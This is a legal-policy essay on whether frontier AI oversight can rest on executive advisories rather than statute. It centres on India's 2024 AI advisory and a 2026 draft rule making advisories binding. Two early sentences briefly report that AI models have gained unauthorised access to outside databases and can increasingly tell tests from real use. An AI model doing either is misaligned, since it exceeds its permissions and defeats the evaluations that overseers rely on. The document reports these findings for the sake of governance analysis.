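# Can Frontier AI Oversight Rest on Executive Advisories Rather Than Statute?

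## Government instruments and what each can require

Frontier AI oversight is government supervision of the most capable general-purpose AI models, especially before their release. Some legislatures, including those of California and the European Union, have passed laws on it. Elsewhere, ministers, presidents and agencies have acted without new laws, through advisories, executive orders, agreements and letters to individual companies. The choice of instrument determines what a government can require of a developer, whether a court would enforce the requirement, and how easily the next government can drop it.

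A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the term has no single agreed definition, and under the usual wording the threshold moves as the technology does. Governments want to see such models before release because some harms are hard to undo afterwards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts. By November 2026, models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Both works describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench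 rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. An advisory looks attractive here because a ministry can issue it quickly and change it when the evidence changes.

### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

In order of legal strength, a government's instruments run from the statute down to the informal request.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it, and how fast (mainly US practice) | Can a court review it? (mainly US law) |
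|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms | The legislature, by passing another law; often years | Yes, against the constitution |
| Delegated rule | A minister or agency, under a power in a statute | Everyone within its terms | The same body, by repeating the rule-making procedure, usually over months; the legislature | Yes, once the rule takes effect |
| Order to a named company | An agency, under a power in a statute | That company | The agency, as soon as it decides to | Usually, once the order is final |
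| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; private companies only where a statute or the constitution gives it that effect | The same president or a successor, in a day | Yes, usually through a suit against the officials who carry it out |
| Advisory | A ministry or agency | Nobody, in law | The ministry or agency, in days | Uncertain; often only after the agency acts on it |
| Negotiated agreement | A government and a company | The parties, if the terms are binding; many are only promises | Either side, at will, unless the terms are binding | Seldom, unless the terms are binding |
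| Informal request | Any official | Nobody | The official, at once | Rarely |

A statute is the hardest of these instruments to undo, because only a later law can change it. It can also impose detailed duties. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, a developer must publish a report on a new model before or when releasing it. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

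A statute's permanence is a drawback in a field that moves quickly. The California legislature defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A year later, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that figure, including some that had advanced the frontier. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them.

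Delegated rules avoid some of that delay. The legislature passes a statute once, and a minister or agency fills in the details with binding rules. In the EU's AI Act, for example, *Article 52* empowers the European Commission to update the criteria for designating a model as presenting "systemic risk", the category that carries the heaviest duties. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes this procedure, known as notice and comment. An agency must generally repeat it to repeal a rule. Congress can cancel a rule faster if both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it.

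Some statutes let an authority give instructions to one company. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Although the Article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The order's force comes from the statute, so a letter in the same words from an authority without that statute would be an informal request.

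A US president can use executive orders to instruct federal agencies, but these orders, too, have legal effect only if they rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. For example, the Defense Production Act authorises the president to require companies to give priority to contracts related to national defence. When someone disputes an order, courts commonly start from three categories that Justice Robert Jackson described in 1952. The president's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action and weakest where the action goes against the will of Congress. The outcome is hard to predict in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

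An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. A new president can normally revoke it immediately, without consulting the other branches. An executive order also does not necessarily give the government power over developers. Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on reviewing frontier models, gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

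An advisory, which American lawyers call guidance, has even less legal force. It explains how an agency reads existing law or intends to use its discretion, but it creates no new duty. India's technology ministry used an advisory in March 2024 to tell developers to seek permission for certain AI models. In the United States, agencies can issue and revoke guidance faster than rules, with less work and less public involvement. Companies may feel pressure to follow guidance even when the agency does not intend it to be binding. Critics describe this as a way around notice and comment. Defenders answer that guidance tells companies early how an agency is likely to act, and they cite empirical research to dispute the charge that agencies use it to escape scrutiny.

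Negotiated agreements are harder to classify because their strength depends on their terms. If a developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its conduct. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a softer arrangement that companies sign voluntarily. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The Commission has nonetheless told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

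The weakest instrument is an informal request made by telephone, in a meeting or by email. Before August 2026, the EU's AI Office had little else to use on developers of general-purpose models. Such requests leave few records and are the hardest to challenge in court. US courts normally review only "final" agency action. To be final, an action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* explains. One federal appeals court declined to review a document titled "Final Guidance" because companies could ignore it without legal consequences. The same court later accepted that an agency's findings could count as final where everyone could see how the agency would act.

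### Notification, testing, approval and recall

A government can use any of these instruments to ask for notification, testing, approval or recall. Press reports and officials often speak of "review" or "oversight" without saying which of the four they mean.

A notification rule requires a developer to tell the government something. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer takes on extra duties, but it does not need permission to release the model or keep it on the market.

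Testing means that the government, or an expert it appoints, examines the model. The AI Act also provides for testing by letting the AI Office demand access to a model, including its source code, when the documents it has received are not enough. Testing only produces information, so a government that dislikes the result needs a separate power to stop the release. The information is also limited, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap" and adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

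That other power is approval, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes as requiring licences and certificates before a company may develop, produce or sell a product. The paper draws on the American regimes for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. For AI, a government could require approval at any of three points: before training, before the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or before it offers internet access to a model on its own servers. If the regulator refuses at any of these points, the developer must stop. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators were negotiating a draft bill with a power of this kind in September 2026.

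Recall powers apply after a model is released. The EU can have a model withdrawn, and an American bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can call back copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. The case for examining a model before release is therefore strongest when its weights will be downloadable, because recall would come too late to do much.

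A government can tighten its requirements on AI developers in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval before they start. Only the last stage lets the government block a training run. A government most needs a statute for this stage, because it would be forbidding something the law otherwise permits.

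### Lawfulness, practical force and durability

A measure has legal force if a court would enforce it against someone who disobeys it. It has practical force to the degree that developers change what they do to obey it, whether or not a court would make them. Measures often have one kind of force without the other, and a measure with either may still disappear at the next election. Any measure that a government uses on developers can therefore be tested for lawfulness, practical force and durability. It is lawful if the body that made it had the power to act and followed the required procedure, and durable if it outlasts the minister or government that made it.

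In a hypothetical case, a ministry official emails a developer a week before a planned model release and asks it to wait until the ministry has cleared the model. No statute gives the ministry the power to clear models.

The email has no legal force, so no court would fine the company for releasing the model on the planned day. Whether the email is lawful depends on its wording. An official who merely asks the company to wait has probably done nothing wrong. If the official writes that the company must wait, or hints that an unrelated permit will otherwise be slow to arrive, the ministry is claiming a power it lacks, which lawyers would call acting ultra vires.

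The email may work very well in practice. Suppose the company sells software to the government, needs permits for a data centre and expects parliament to regulate AI within a year, so it waits five weeks. A foreign rival with no office in the country gets the same email and releases its model on schedule. The companies respond differently because only the first has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, regardless of which model is more dangerous.

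The email does worst on durability. Six months later a new minister takes over and the official moves to another post. Nobody withdraws the request, because there was never a formal document to withdraw, and the company does not know whether its next model needs clearance too. The opposite result is just as possible, since a legislature might pass a notification law with a token fine and no staff to check compliance. The statute would be lawful and could remain in force for decades while developers filed their notices late or not at all.

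If enough developers wait after emails like this one, the country has de facto licensing, because companies hold back their models until officials consent even though no law requires it. A court may then never rule on whether this is lawful. A company that waits has usually decided that a dispute with the ministry would hurt it more than the delay, so it has little reason to sue. If it did sue, the ministry could reply that it had only made a request.

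## India's 2024 advisory and the power to demand permission

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told internet companies to get the government's permission before offering certain AI models to people in India. It did this in a two-page advisory, without a new law, and dropped the demand two weeks later. This is the clearest case of a government using an advisory to seek approval before deployment, so it is useful for examining where the power to forbid a release comes from.

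### What the ministry demanded

The advisory followed a dispute over Gemini, Google's chatbot, as a general election approached. A journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the answer angered the government, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said that the answer violated criminal law and the rules for online intermediaries. He wrote on X that unreliability did not exempt an AI platform from Indian law (datenschutz notizen, *A Tale of Two Advisories*).

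MeitY was already using advisories to tell companies how to handle AI. In November 2023 it asked large social media services to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint (Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). On 26 December it reminded all intermediaries of their duties under the IT Rules 2021, which govern online content. In its March advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the ministry complained that companies were neglecting their "due diligence", the precautions that Indian law expects of online intermediaries.

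Two Indian law firms compared this advisory's clauses with those of its 15 March replacement: AZB & Partners in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and Saraf and Partners in *Advisory on AI Usage by Platforms and Intermediaries*.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | Companies must ensure that AI on their services does not let users post or share content that the IT Rules treat as unlawful, or break the IT Act | Kept, and widened to content that is unlawful under any other law |
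| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections | Kept |
| Permission | Companies need the government's "explicit permission" to offer under-tested or unreliable models to users in India | Dropped |
| Labels | Companies must label such models to warn that the output may be wrong, and may add a consent pop-up | Kept, with equivalents to the pop-up allowed |
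| Terms of service | Companies must tell users what follows from dealing in unlawful content, such as losing an account | Kept |
| Metadata | Synthetic text, sound or images that could serve as misinformation or deepfakes should carry a permanent marker that can identify the service used, the user or the first originator | Kept in part; the marker should identify the service and anyone who later alters the content |
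| Penalties | Breaches of the IT Act or IT Rules may lead to prosecution | Kept |
| Status report | Companies should report to the ministry within 15 days on what they have done | Dropped |

In the March text, MeitY "advised" companies to comply and "requested" the status report, but wrote that they "must" have permission to release an unreliable model. It threatened prosecution only for breaches of the Act and the Rules, and named no penalty for ignoring the advisory itself. A worried company could easily miss that distinction. An official in the ministry's cyber law group signed the document.

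The ministry also gave companies no application form, no test that a model had to pass and no deadline for an official answer. Sinha pointed out that neither Indian law nor the scientific literature settles what "undertested" or "unreliable" means, which made meaningful compliance almost impossible. Every large language model sometimes produces false statements, so on a literal reading the clause covered all of them.

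### Two weeks of clarification

The technology industry was hostile to the advisory. Start-up founders complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval process. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the Indian legal site IPRMENTLAW. Other critics warned of a new "licence raj", the Indian name for the industrial permit system that the country largely dismantled in 1991.

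Both responsible ministers then publicly narrowed the advisory. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that it applied to "significant platforms" and that start-ups would not need permission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, said the same day that it concerned models on social media platforms and that companies should test a model properly before releasing it (Lokmat Times, 2024). He also limited it to "significant social media intermediaries", a category in the IT Rules for services with more users than a government-set threshold. Both ministers called the advisory non-binding and encouraged companies to follow it voluntarily, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

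These statements reassured people but did not settle whom the advisory covered. "Significant platform" is not a term in Indian law, and a start-up can have millions of users. Vaishnaw's statement seems to exclude a chatbot on a company's own website, although a chatbot's answer had started the affair. More importantly, a minister's post on X does not amend a ministry's document. AZB & Partners noted that MeitY did not add these limits to the revised advisory either, so both versions were addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, whatever their size.

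MeitY issued the replacement on the evening of Friday 15 March. It removed the permission requirement and the status report due the next day, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Labelling became the main duty for unreliable models.

The ministry sent the new text to eight named intermediaries but not to Adobe or the Indian developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. The Internet Governance Project had already contrasted the treatment of Google with that of Krutrim, whose chatbot had also given users invented information after its February launch but drew much less attention. Officials can choose who receives a letter, whereas a company that thinks officials have singled it out under a statute or rule can point to the text.

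### Looking for the power in the IT Act

Sinha observed that MeitY had cited no law enabling it to demand prior approval. It had cited due diligence obligations under the Information Technology Act 2000 and the IT Rules. The provisions to check for a licensing power are therefore section 79 of the Act, which makes due diligence a condition of the "safe harbour" for intermediaries, and Rule 3(1)(b), which lists the content they must try to keep off their services.

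Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for information that other people put on its service. The section is in the law database of UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, and Indian Kanoon's *Section 79(2) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* gives the conditions in full. The intermediary must either only provide access to a system for transmitting or hosting other people's information, or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its content. Either way, it must also observe due diligence and "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". It loses the protection if it takes part in the unlawful act or fails to remove unlawful material after learning of it. The section provides a defence in a lawsuit or prosecution, but it does not give any official the power to stop a company from launching a product.

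The ministry's best textual argument is that an advisory counts as a prescribed guideline, which would let MeitY make official permission a condition of safe harbour. But the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules made under it, and the government must lay such rules before Parliament. A letter signed by an official does not meet that definition, a gap that MeitY proposed to close in 2026 with a draft rule on obeying advisories. Even a properly made guideline under section 79 would only change when an intermediary has immunity, and would not make releasing a model unlawful.

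Rule 3(1)(b) does not help the ministry either. It requires an intermediary to tell users its terms, and to make "reasonable efforts" not to host eleven kinds of content and to stop users from posting them. These include obscene material, material harmful to children, impersonation, knowingly false information, computer viruses and threats to national security. The list covers content and does not include untested software. One item, online games that nobody has verified as permissible, comes close to an approval scheme. The government therefore knew how to write prior approval of a product into these Rules, but it had written nothing similar for AI models. When Sinha wrote, 17 petitions against the Rules themselves were pending in Indian courts.

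#### Is a model developer an intermediary?

All of this assumes that the companies are intermediaries. The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on another person's behalf, or provides a service in relation to it. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* lists telecom operators, cloud hosts and online marketplaces as typical examples. MeitY also addressed its advisory to "platforms", but neither the Act nor the Rules define that word, and using it in an advisory cannot bring new companies under the Act.

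When a user posts a false accusation against a politician on a social network, the network only hosts the user's words. But if the user asks a chatbot about the politician and it produces the same accusation, the company's own model has composed the sentence. It is hard to call that sentence third-party information, or to argue that the company did not select its content. A developer could reply that the user started the exchange and that the company provides a service in relation to the user's prompt. A court might accept this for the prompt itself, for conversations that users publish, or for a company that hosts models made by others. The Internet Governance Project found no explicit mention of AI models in the Rules' definition of an intermediary and thought a court challenge was possible.

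The threat of losing safe harbour is therefore weakest against the companies that matter most to frontier oversight. A firm that only trains models and sells access to them may have no safe harbour for its models' output, and so may have nothing to lose by ignoring the advisory. Google is more exposed because it also runs YouTube, where section 79 protects it from claims over the many videos other people upload.

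#### What disobedience would have cost

A company that released an unreliable model without permission would not have committed an offence. It would face a case only if someone complained that a particular output had harmed them, for example by defaming them. A court would then decide whether the output broke the law and whether the company was responsible for it. Safe harbour would matter only as a possible defence, and a company that lost it could still defend itself under ordinary law.

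The government described the risk more starkly in February 2024, when it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, in an answer about its December advisory, that an intermediary that did not comply with the IT Rules would automatically lose its exemption under section 79. That is a serious threat to a large social network. But failing to ask permission would trigger that loss only if the due diligence required by the Rules included asking, and nothing in Rule 3(1)(b) requires it.

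In a second post on 4 March, Chandrasekhar presented permission as a benefit to companies. He argued that platforms that put "lab level" or under-tested AI on the public internet could face criminal liability and lose safe harbour, and that they could protect themselves by asking the government first. Sinha asked what law allowed the government to offer such protection, and why it would deny it to start-ups. The first question is hard to answer because Section 79 does not make a ministry's consent a defence. A person defamed by the model could still sue, and the judge would have no reason to treat the permission as decisive.

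### The constitutional rule against restriction without law

If the IT Act contains no power to license models, the government might still claim a general executive power to supervise them. The case most favourable to that claim is *Rai Sahib Ram Jawaya Kapur v. The State of Punjab* (1955). Private publishers in Punjab had submitted their school textbooks for the state's approval. The state then began to publish its own, and to approve books from authors who gave it the copyright in exchange for royalties. A publishing firm argued that the government could not enter this business without legislation. The Supreme Court of India disagreed and held that executive power extends to subjects on which the legislature could pass laws, even before it has passed any. It also found that the firm had lost only the chance to sell to particular customers, which was not a legal right.

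The judgment would support a good deal of AI policy. The Indian government could probably decide by internal instruction which models its departments may buy, since no developer has a right to sell to the government. It could probably also set up a voluntary testing laboratory for developers. Demanding that companies get officials' consent before releasing a model to the public is different, because it restricts their dealings with everyone other than the government.

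The leading case on such restrictions is *Kharak Singh Vs. The State of U. P. & Others* (1962). Police in Uttar Pradesh had arrested Kharak Singh over a gang robbery, released him for lack of evidence, and then put him under surveillance, watching his movements and coming to his house at night. The state's lawyer first tried to base the police regulations on the Police Act, but then conceded that they were only departmental instructions. The Supreme Court held that such instructions were not "a law" that could restrict the freedoms in Article 19 of the constitution. The state had also argued that the surveillance was reasonable and aimed only at likely criminals. The judges replied that these arguments might have carried great weight if the regulations had been law, but were irrelevant because the regulations were not. For AI oversight, this means that evidence of danger, however strong,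 cannot make up for the lack of a statute.

Five years later the Court stated the rule more broadly in *State of Madhya Pradesh Vs. Thakur Bharat Singh* (1967). The state had ordered Singh to leave one district, live in a town in another, and report to the police at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. every day. The Court struck down the part of the statute that let the state choose where he lived. The state argued that a national emergency, which suspends Article 19, still protected the order. The Court answered that executive action that prejudices any person "must have the authority of law to support it", and that the emergency did not change this. The state's lawyer also relied on the textbook case, but the Court explained that Punjab had only gone into trade in that case and had infringed nobody's rights.

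*Bijoe Emmanuel & Ors. Vs. State of Kerala & Ors* (1986) is the closest of these cases to an advisory, because it concerned circulars. Three Jehovah's Witness children stood for the national anthem at their school in Kerala but, for religious reasons, did not sing it. The headmistress expelled them on the instructions of an education official, and the department defended the expulsion with two circulars. The Supreme Court found that the circulars had no statutory basis and could not justify restricting the children's freedom of expression, and it ordered the school to take them back. The Supreme Court of India (2013) later repeated the general point, holding that executive instructions without statutory force cannot override law.

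An Indian founder could use these judgments to challenge a compulsory permission requirement. Under Article 19, the government may limit freedom of speech or the freedom to carry on a business only by a law that imposes reasonable restrictions. Article 19 protects citizens, so Google would find it harder to use, but the company could rely on the wider 1967 rule, which covers prejudice to "any person". The law is less settled when officials issue instructions under a statute, since Indian courts have sometimes treated these as binding. That uncertainty is of little help to MeitY, which did not identify any provision of the IT Act under which it could have required permission.

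### The government's best reply

The government could answer that the advisory imposed no restriction, because it only reminded companies of duties they already had. Officials have consistently presented MeitY's advisories this way, including on the website of Digital India, the government's digital programme. In his second post, Chandrasekhar likewise pointed to existing liabilities under the IT Act and criminal law.

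This reply is right about some of the clauses. The duty to warn users about unlawful content repeats Rule 3(1)(c), as AZB & Partners noted, and the paragraph on penalties adds no offence. The clause on unlawful content is close to Rule 3(1)(b), although MeitY told companies to "ensure" a result and the Rule requires only reasonable efforts. But bias and discrimination do not appear in the Rule's list, and MeitY did not define them. The permission requirement and the 15-day report have no counterpart in section 79 or Rule 3(1)(b).

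"Due diligence" is an open standard, and a ministry may reasonably tell companies how it interprets it. It could say that a careful company tests a model before launch and warns users about errors. That interpretation would support most of the 15 March text, but not the permission clause, because a company can take every sensible precaution without asking an official for consent.

The government could also argue that companies were free to ignore the advisory. *Kharak Singh* offers some support for this argument. The majority struck down the night visits but allowed the police to keep watching the house and making inquiries. It reasoned that only a direct and tangible interference infringes a right, and that a suspect could refuse to answer police questions because no law punished silence. An advisory that nobody has to follow might pass the same test. Ministers said the advisory was not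 binding, which supports the government's argument, and the privacy association IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* treats advisories as non-binding signs of official thinking. But Saraf and Partners concluded from the wording, and from officials' later comments, that the government expected companies to comply. If they were right, the permission requirement needed a law to authorize it.

No court has decided between these readings. The government withdrew its permission requirement after 14 days, before any judge could rule on it. Sinha had already likened the advisory to a draft encryption policy that India abandoned within a month in 2015. The remaining duties lasted longer. MeitY later issued another advisory as a continuation of the 15 March text, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms*. The Northeast Herald's *Centre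 warns social media platforms of legal action over obscene, unlawful content* reported that MeitY issued an advisory on 29 December 2025 again reminding platforms that their protection under section 79 depends on due diligence.

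## India's 2026 proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published draft Rule 3(4), which would add to the IT Rules a general duty for online intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories. The ministry had withdrawn its permission requirement for AI models two years earlier, and its advisories still created no duties of their own. The draft raises a legal difficulty because it would use one binding rule to give force to advisories the ministry has not yet written.

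### What the draft says

The text appears in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026). An intermediary would have to obey any "clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline" that MeitY issues by written order. The document must concern the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of Part II of the IT Rules, which contains the due diligence duties. It must also:

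- be in writing;
- name the statutory provision or other legal basis for it;
- state its scope, the intermediaries it covers and what they have to do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

A final clause would make compliance with advisories part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignored one could lose its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that, until now, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any defined legal consequence. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva describes platforms' past compliance as risk management.

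It is unclear how much legal immunity a company would lose by disobeying an advisory. ThePrint reads the draft as exposing the company to liability for everything on its platform. Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, a response from a research centre at National Law University Delhi, expect it to lose immunity only for the content that the advisory concerned. Liability for everything would threaten a large social network's whole business, while liability for that content alone would be closer to an ordinary legal risk.

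The draft does not require MeitY to publish its advisories or to consult anyone before issuing them. The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) points to recent telecoms directions on pre-installing Sanchar Saathi, a government security app, and on tying messaging accounts to SIM cards. The telecoms department sent these directly to companies, and the public learned of them from journalists and online commentators. An unpublished advisory on AI models would be hard for a start-up to follow or for anyone else to challenge.

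### Still a draft

MeitY first set a public comment deadline of 14 April, then extended it twice and closed the consultation on 7 May. It received between 4,000 and 7,000 emails, according to an unnamed senior official in ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026). The official expected the ministry to notify the final rules (publish them in the official gazette so that they take effect) by the end of May.

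That did not happen on schedule. On 22 August another official said MeitY might notify the rule on advisories separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). There is no clear sign that it had done so by early December. Unless a notification has gone unnoticed, Rule 3(4) remains a proposal and MeitY's advisories have the same legal status as in 2024.

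### Can a rule hand on the power to make rules?

Critics argue that the draft would exceed the ministry's legal powers (ultra vires) even if MeitY notified it correctly. In section 87 of the IT Act, Parliament gave the government limited power to make rules to carry out the Act, including rules on what intermediaries must do to keep their safe harbour. As Sarkar and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has held since the 1950s that a rule is invalid if it authorises something the parent Act does not.

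When Parliament delegated the power to make rules, it also required the government, under Section 87(3), to lay every rule before both Houses, which can then amend or annul it. Advisories never go to Parliament. If MeitY could create duties by advisory, members would see only the one-paragraph rule that made advisories binding, not the duties later imposed under it.

The critics next argue that a body with delegated power may not pass it on without the consent of whoever delegated it, which is known as the rule against sub-delegation. The rule fits this case imperfectly, because the ministry that drafts the rules would also write the advisories, so there would be no new decision-maker. The more serious objection is procedural, because MeitY could do by letter what it must now do through a rule that goes before Parliament. The critics therefore conclude that an advisory imposing a new duty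 would lack authority, even if Rule 3(4) required compliance with it.

The conclusion is stronger for new duties than for details. A rule can reasonably leave the format of a label or the address for a report to a later notice, and a court would be unlikely to object if MeitY used Rule 3(4) for that. The critics' point about Parliament is also weaker than they suggest. In *Atlas Cycle Industries v State of Haryana* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld an order that the government had failed to lay before Parliament, because it read that statute's laying requirement as directory rather than mandatory. The critics can answer that a single lapse differs from a standing arrangement for avoiding Parliament.

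Rule 3(4) would also rest on rules whose validity is in doubt. Before the government adopted the IT Rules in 2021, two of its advisers warned that parts of the rules went beyond the Act, according to the Indian news site Article 14. The advisers suggested that Parliament might have to amend the Act to support the rules.

### MeitY's reply

S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, answered the critics at a press briefing on 7 April, saying that the amendments "do not in any way actually give us wider powers" (*IT Rules tweaks are clarificatory, not expansion of powers*). Platforms had asked whether advisories were binding, and the ministry wanted to tell them. It planned to collect all its advisories in one document and drop anything inconsistent. "We can't create a new law," he said, according to ThePrint's *MeitY secretary says every social media user posting on current affairs*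 (2026). He also suggested that the ministry might consult companies more fully before issuing advisories, according to CIO Insider's *IT Rules Tweaks don't Expand Powers, May Ease Norms* (2026).

The draft gives him some support. It requires an advisory to cite its legal basis and be consistent with the Act, so in principle MeitY could not use one to create a new obligation. A single public list of advisories would also help companies, which now have to work out which old ones still matter.

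But the rule would be unnecessary if advisories had always been binding. MeitY wrote in its notice that the amendments are meant to "strengthen enforceability of Ministry directions". The consistency requirement is also weaker than it looks, because MeitY would be the first to judge whether its own advisory met it. A company that disagreed could challenge the advisory in court first, or ignore it and risk losing its safe harbour. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, predicted that companies would over-comply, even with vague instructions, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

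Krishnan's account also leaves the status of old advisories uncertain. SFLC.in assumed that only advisories issued after the rule took effect would be binding. Krishnan said the obligation had "always existed", so the question of retrospective effect did not arise. On his view, the AI advisory of 15 March 2024, which included an instruction to label unreliable models, could become enforceable once the ministry added it to the collection.

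### A new permission requirement under Rule 3(4)

Suppose MeitY notifies the rule and then writes to all intermediaries, telling them not to offer a new frontier model in India without its written permission. This time the letter defines a frontier model, sets a deadline for the ministry's answer and cites a legal basis. The most likely basis is a duty the government added to the IT Rules in February 2026, which requires intermediaries to use technical measures against unlawful AI-generated content.

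MeitY would say that it cannot know whether those measures work until it has examined the model, so asking for permission merely implements the existing duty. A company would reply that it can install safeguards without an official's consent.

The ministry's general defence of Rule 3(4) would then count against the permission requirement. If the rule only lets MeitY clarify existing duties, as Krishnan said, it does not cover that requirement. If the rule does let MeitY create an approval system by letter, the critics are right that it goes further than section 87 allows. The rule is therefore most likely to survive in court if it is read narrowly, and on that reading it cannot support pre-deployment approval. It might still support a milder measure, such as asking intermediaries to document how they tested a chatbot for unlawful output.

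The advisory might also not bind the companies it was aimed at, because Rule 3(4) would apply only to intermediaries and many model developers may not be intermediaries. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that an AI service's status depends on what the service does, which left the question open (*AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026)).

### How courts have treated similar measures

Indian courts have not ruled on the draft, but they have ruled on other measures that officials adopted without a new act of Parliament. The results are mixed, and the ministry won one of the most recent cases.

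#### The central bank's cryptocurrency circular

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, began warning the public about virtual currencies in 2013. In April 2018 it issued a circular ordering banks and other firms it supervised to stop serving anyone who dealt in them. Trading remained legal, but exchanges could no longer use the banking system to move their customers' rupees. Zebpay, one of the largest, stopped trading in India within months. An industry group challenged the circular in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v Reserve Bank of India* (2020).

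The Supreme Court held that the central bank had the power to act, because Parliament had given it broad authority over banks and payment systems. The judges rejected the argument that virtual currencies lay outside its remit. But they set the circular aside because it disproportionately restricted the freedom to carry on a business. The bank had not shown that dealing with the exchanges had harmed any firm it supervised. The Court also noted that the government had not settled on a policy, since its committees had produced two draft bills that took opposite positions on virtual currencies.

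The case helps MeitY only by confirming that an Indian regulator can impose a drastic restriction by circular when a statute clearly supports it. MeitY has no comparable statute for AI models. The state had the same problem in *Kharak Singh*, the surveillance case, where it offered reasons but had no law. Even with a statute, MeitY would need evidence that the models it was holding back had caused or threatened harm, which is where the central bank fell short. It would also need to explain why testing or labelling would not be enough.

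The circular was in force for almost two years before the Court struck it down. Some banks kept citing it to customers afterwards, and in May 2021 the central bank had to tell them to stop.

#### The government's fact-check unit

*Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) is closer to Rule 3(4), because it concerned an amendment to the same IT Rules. MeitY's April 2023 amendment provided for a government unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the central government's business. Intermediaries would have to make reasonable efforts not to host what the unit flagged, or risk losing their safe harbour. Kamra, a comedian who often mocks the government, argued that this would lead platforms to remove satire and criticism.

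Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck it down, partly because the government would be judging claims about itself. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it as a measure against deliberate falsehood. The court referred the case to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who sided with Patel in September. Chandurkar found the words "fake", "false" and "misleading" too vague and the restriction on speech unconstitutional. He also held that the amendment went beyond the IT Act.

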